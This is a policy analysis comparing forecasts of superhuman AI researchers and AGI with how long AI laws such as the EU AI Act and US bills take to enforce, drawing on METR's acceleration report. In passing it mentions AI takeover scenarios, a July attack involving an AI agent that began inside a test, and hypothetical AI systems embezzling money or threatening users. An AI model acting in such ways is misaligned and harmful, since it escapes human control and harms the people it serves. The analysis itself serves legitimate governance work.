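| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | 2027 | 17 months |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | 20 months |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Mid-2028 | About 2 years |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 | About 2 years |
| Automated coder (Lifland, April 2026) | Mid-2030 | About 4 years |
| General AI with robotics (Metaculus) | October 2032 | About 6 years |
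| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | About 24 years |

None of these milestones is transformative AI, which has to actually change the economy and society. A company could have an AI that can do all office work months or years before most offices use it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world, the "point of no return" after which people can no longer change course, and an obvious AI takeover. The point of no return is the deadline that matters for rules, but nobody in the table forecasts it directly.

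The gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects a disagreement about how fast AI is improving, not different definitions. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything could well arrive before 2028, and that AI would have to be more capable than the AGI the panel expects in 2050. However, the panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

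### The November revisions

Most of that evidence came from one report. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

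Lifland and his co-authors take this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what the benchmark figure implies (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They then extend several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising experiments, points to July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated points to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028.

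Several methods give similar dates, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they rely heavily on data from one company. Some of the data is also poor. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that they could work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of the conclusions matched his own and that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That risk is a good reason to withhold the evidence, but readers then have to rely on METR's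 judgement.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving more slowly at real work than benchmark trends suggest. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than benchmark tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmarks predicted. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam and METR could both be right about different companies. Both could also be right about the same company if AI is improving faster at easily graded tasks than at the rest of the job. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that success on benchmarks will lead to a superhuman researcher on the predicted schedule.

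thezvi, who took METR's report seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, though, thezvi would be surprised if nothing close had appeared by the end of 2028. According to thezvi's newsletter, Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he has called for a pause.

These experts became more alarmed after someone measured what AI could do, and no new disaster prompted them. That fits the rival explanation, in which capability drives concern, better than the prediction about visible harm. The July attack on Hugging Face may also have made the report's audience more receptive, but nobody has tested that.

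### How long rules take

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example of how long binding AI rules take to make. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. It entered into force in August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began a year later. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, about 5.3 years after its proposal. Negotiation took half of that time, and phasing in the rules took the rest.

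That figure overstates the delay in one respect. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Enforcement of those rules began 3.7 years after ChatGPT appeared. Other rules are taking longer. Under the 2026 amendments, the first duties for high-risk AI systems will start in December 2027, 6.6 years after the proposal.

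American laws have moved faster, but they usually require less. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, and it mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Rules | Starting point | Start of duties or enforcement | Delay | Same delay from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 year | July 2027 |
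| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 years | May 2028 |
| Take It Down Act, duties for websites | Fake images at a Texas school, October 2023 | May 2026 | 2.6 years | February 2029 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2026 | 3.7 years | March 2030 |
| The same EU rules | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 years | Late 2031 |
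| EU high-risk rules | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 years | Early 2033 |

Even a law that has passed can take a long time to have much effect. Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The state had adopted that law by November 2026, so the first audit will come more than a year after adoption.

Voluntary measures are quicker. The White House accord came about two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack. In December the companies that had signed it agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies keep their word, the controls will be in place six months after OpenAI's disclosure. The administration can also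 pressure companies without a new law. A second bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Congress is moving more slowly. Senator John Hickenlooper complained in November that it had made too little progress in the three years since Democrats formed a working group on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats will have more power from January 2027, when they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But if Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

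Attitudes can change faster than laws. In YouGov's polls, attitudes about extinction changed within three months in 2025. But voters can't always act quickly on a new worry. The next US presidential election is in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the AI Futures Project is right, that president will take office more than a year after AI has surpassed the best human AI researchers.

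### When rules would come too late

If legislators began a law in July 2026 and it took as long as the EU's, it would be enforceable in late 2031. That is about four years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman researcher, one year before Metaculus forecasters expect general AI with robotics, and 18 years before the expert panel's median forecast for AGI. If the law took as long as California's, it would start in July 2027, before every date in the forecast table except possibly the earliest. If it took 2.6 years, as the Take It Down Act's duties for websites did, it would start after all the 2027 and 2028 forecast dates but before Lifland's old forecast of mid-2030.

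Someone unsure which forecast to trust can weight them. Suppose they put a 30% chance on the point of no return coming by the end of 2027, 30% on it coming between then and late 2031, and 40% on it coming later. A law with the EU's delay would then have a 40% chance of arriving in time, while one that took effect at the end of 2027 would have a 70% chance. These weights are invented, but they show that how quickly a law takes effect can matter a great deal even to someone who doubts the fastest forecasts.

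The SAFE AI Act is unlikely to meet the earlier date. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of its measures would start in January 2029. However, the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as it passed. A willing secretary could therefore stop a dangerous project well before the government had evaluators or safety standards in place.

The AI Kill Switch Act could work sooner. Representative Ted Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Department of Homeland Security would then have 90 days to write its rules, so they would exist by about April, less than nine months after he introduced the bill. In late November it was still in committee. Lawmakers who hurry can also leave gaps. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI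 Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face came only days before the bill, but it began inside a test, so the bill might not have applied to it.

The July 2026 starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. The first version of the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June, and California and New York already had laws. Earlier work can make a response look faster than it was, as with the search for asteroids and the health regulations that followed SARS.

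The other way to give rules more time is to slow AI down. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If companies built four such models in a row, 90-day waits would add about a year. That could be enough for a law that would otherwise arrive a few months late, but a law as slow as the EU's would need nearly four extra years under the AI Futures Project's forecast.

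### Why faster progress leaves less time to respond

Fast AI progress should produce alarming incidents more often, because more capable agents can do more damage, but it also leaves less time to react before transformative AI arrives. Slow progress gives legislators more time, but people may get used to each new capability and failure.

Slower AI progress can improve the odds of passing a law in time, even if it makes alarming incidents rarer. Suppose the point of no return is 18 months away, and each year has a 60% chance of an incident that prompts a law. If the law takes a year to pass, the incident has to happen in the first six months, which has about a 37% chance (1 − 0.4^0.5). Now suppose the point of no return is ten years away and the annual chance is only 15%. The incident then has to happen in the first nine years, which has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.85⁹).

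But if people become so used to failures that only a third of those events still lead to action, the annual chance falls to 5% and the total to about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹), which removes the advantage of having more time. On the other hand, if the law takes two years instead of one, it can't arrive in time under fast progress. These numbers are also invented, so we can't use them to judge which case is more likely. But the example illustrates that people who hope for a slow transition also need to explain why the public would stay alert.

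If governments wait for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl before acting, they are less likely to act in time. Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply only about a 16% chance of a large AI disaster by 2031. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, or 2% over the six months available if AI progress is fast. The chance would be higher if AI were improving that quickly, but it would have to be many times higher to make a disaster likely within those six months.

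People who learn of an alarming AI incident should usually also reconsider how soon transformative AI will arrive. If the attack on Hugging Face was evidence that agents were more capable than people had thought, it gave governments a reason to act but also suggested they had less time to do so.

### Forecasts of warning shots

Few people have estimated how likely warning shots are to work. One forecaster tried in a comment on Soares's 2022 argument that they probably wouldn't. The forecaster multiplied four rough estimates to get the probability that warning shots would lead to a flourishing future if a catastrophe would happen without them.

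| Step | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% | 75% |
| People working on AI safety have a good plan for responding | 50% | 37.5% |
| They have enough influence to get it carried out | 35% | 13% |
| The plan makes the difference | 5% | 0.66% |

The forecaster thought 0.66% was a fairly high chance of affecting something so important and so hard to change. The estimate is this low almost entirely because of the last step. Without that step, there is an estimated 13% chance that a warning shot happens and leads governments or companies to carry out a prepared plan, which is closer to "taken seriously" in the sense of action that requires sacrifice. If the July attack counts as a warning shot, the first estimate becomes 100%, the 13% rises to 17.5%, and the 0.66% rises to about 0.9%.

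Even the 17.5% counts only plans from people who already worked on AI safety, while a frightened government might act on a plan of its own. The forecast also doesn't cover belief or worry, which could rise a lot without anyone carrying out a plan. The estimates were quick guesses, and if the forecaster had put the last step at 25%, the result would have been 3.3%.

An exchange between two AI safety researchers early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much such forecasts depend on the definition of a warning shot. One defined it as an event that changes the minds of half of current sceptics, and thought almost nothing less than an attempted takeover would qualify. The other expected plenty of smaller failures, such as AI systems embezzling money or threatening users. He put only a 10–20% chance on AI systems all wanting to take over and people seeing nothing frightening until one tries and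 fails. They nearly agreed when they considered events that would convince a tenth of sceptics, or a series of small events that would gradually convince most of them.

### How well such forecasts have done

The incidents of 2026 support the researcher who expected many visible failures short of a takeover attempt. They don't settle whether sceptics will generalise from them, which he thought was the main uncertainty.

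Forecasts of AI progress have changed too much for anyone to rely on a single date. Lifland's median for AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 by November 2025, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. A year later he and his co-authors gave that milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had changed its forecasts only slightly. Three months later, the group inferred from METR's report an acceleration that even its most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance.

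An event with a 4% chance should happen once in 25 such forecasts, so one surprise doesn't prove a model wrong. The acceleration may also have been smaller than 1.7 times, since METR's range starts at 1.3. But other forecasters erred in the same direction. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt among those surprised, because he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Naam is right about real work, there were also large errors in the opposite direction over the same period.

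Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a forecast that will be testable soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, written before METR's report, tries to define "powerful AI" precisely and puts the chance of it arriving by then at about 6%.

Official timetables are unreliable as well. The EU's amendments delayed the first duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Any comparison of an AI forecast with a legal deadline therefore has to allow for both dates to move, and legal deadlines have more often moved later.
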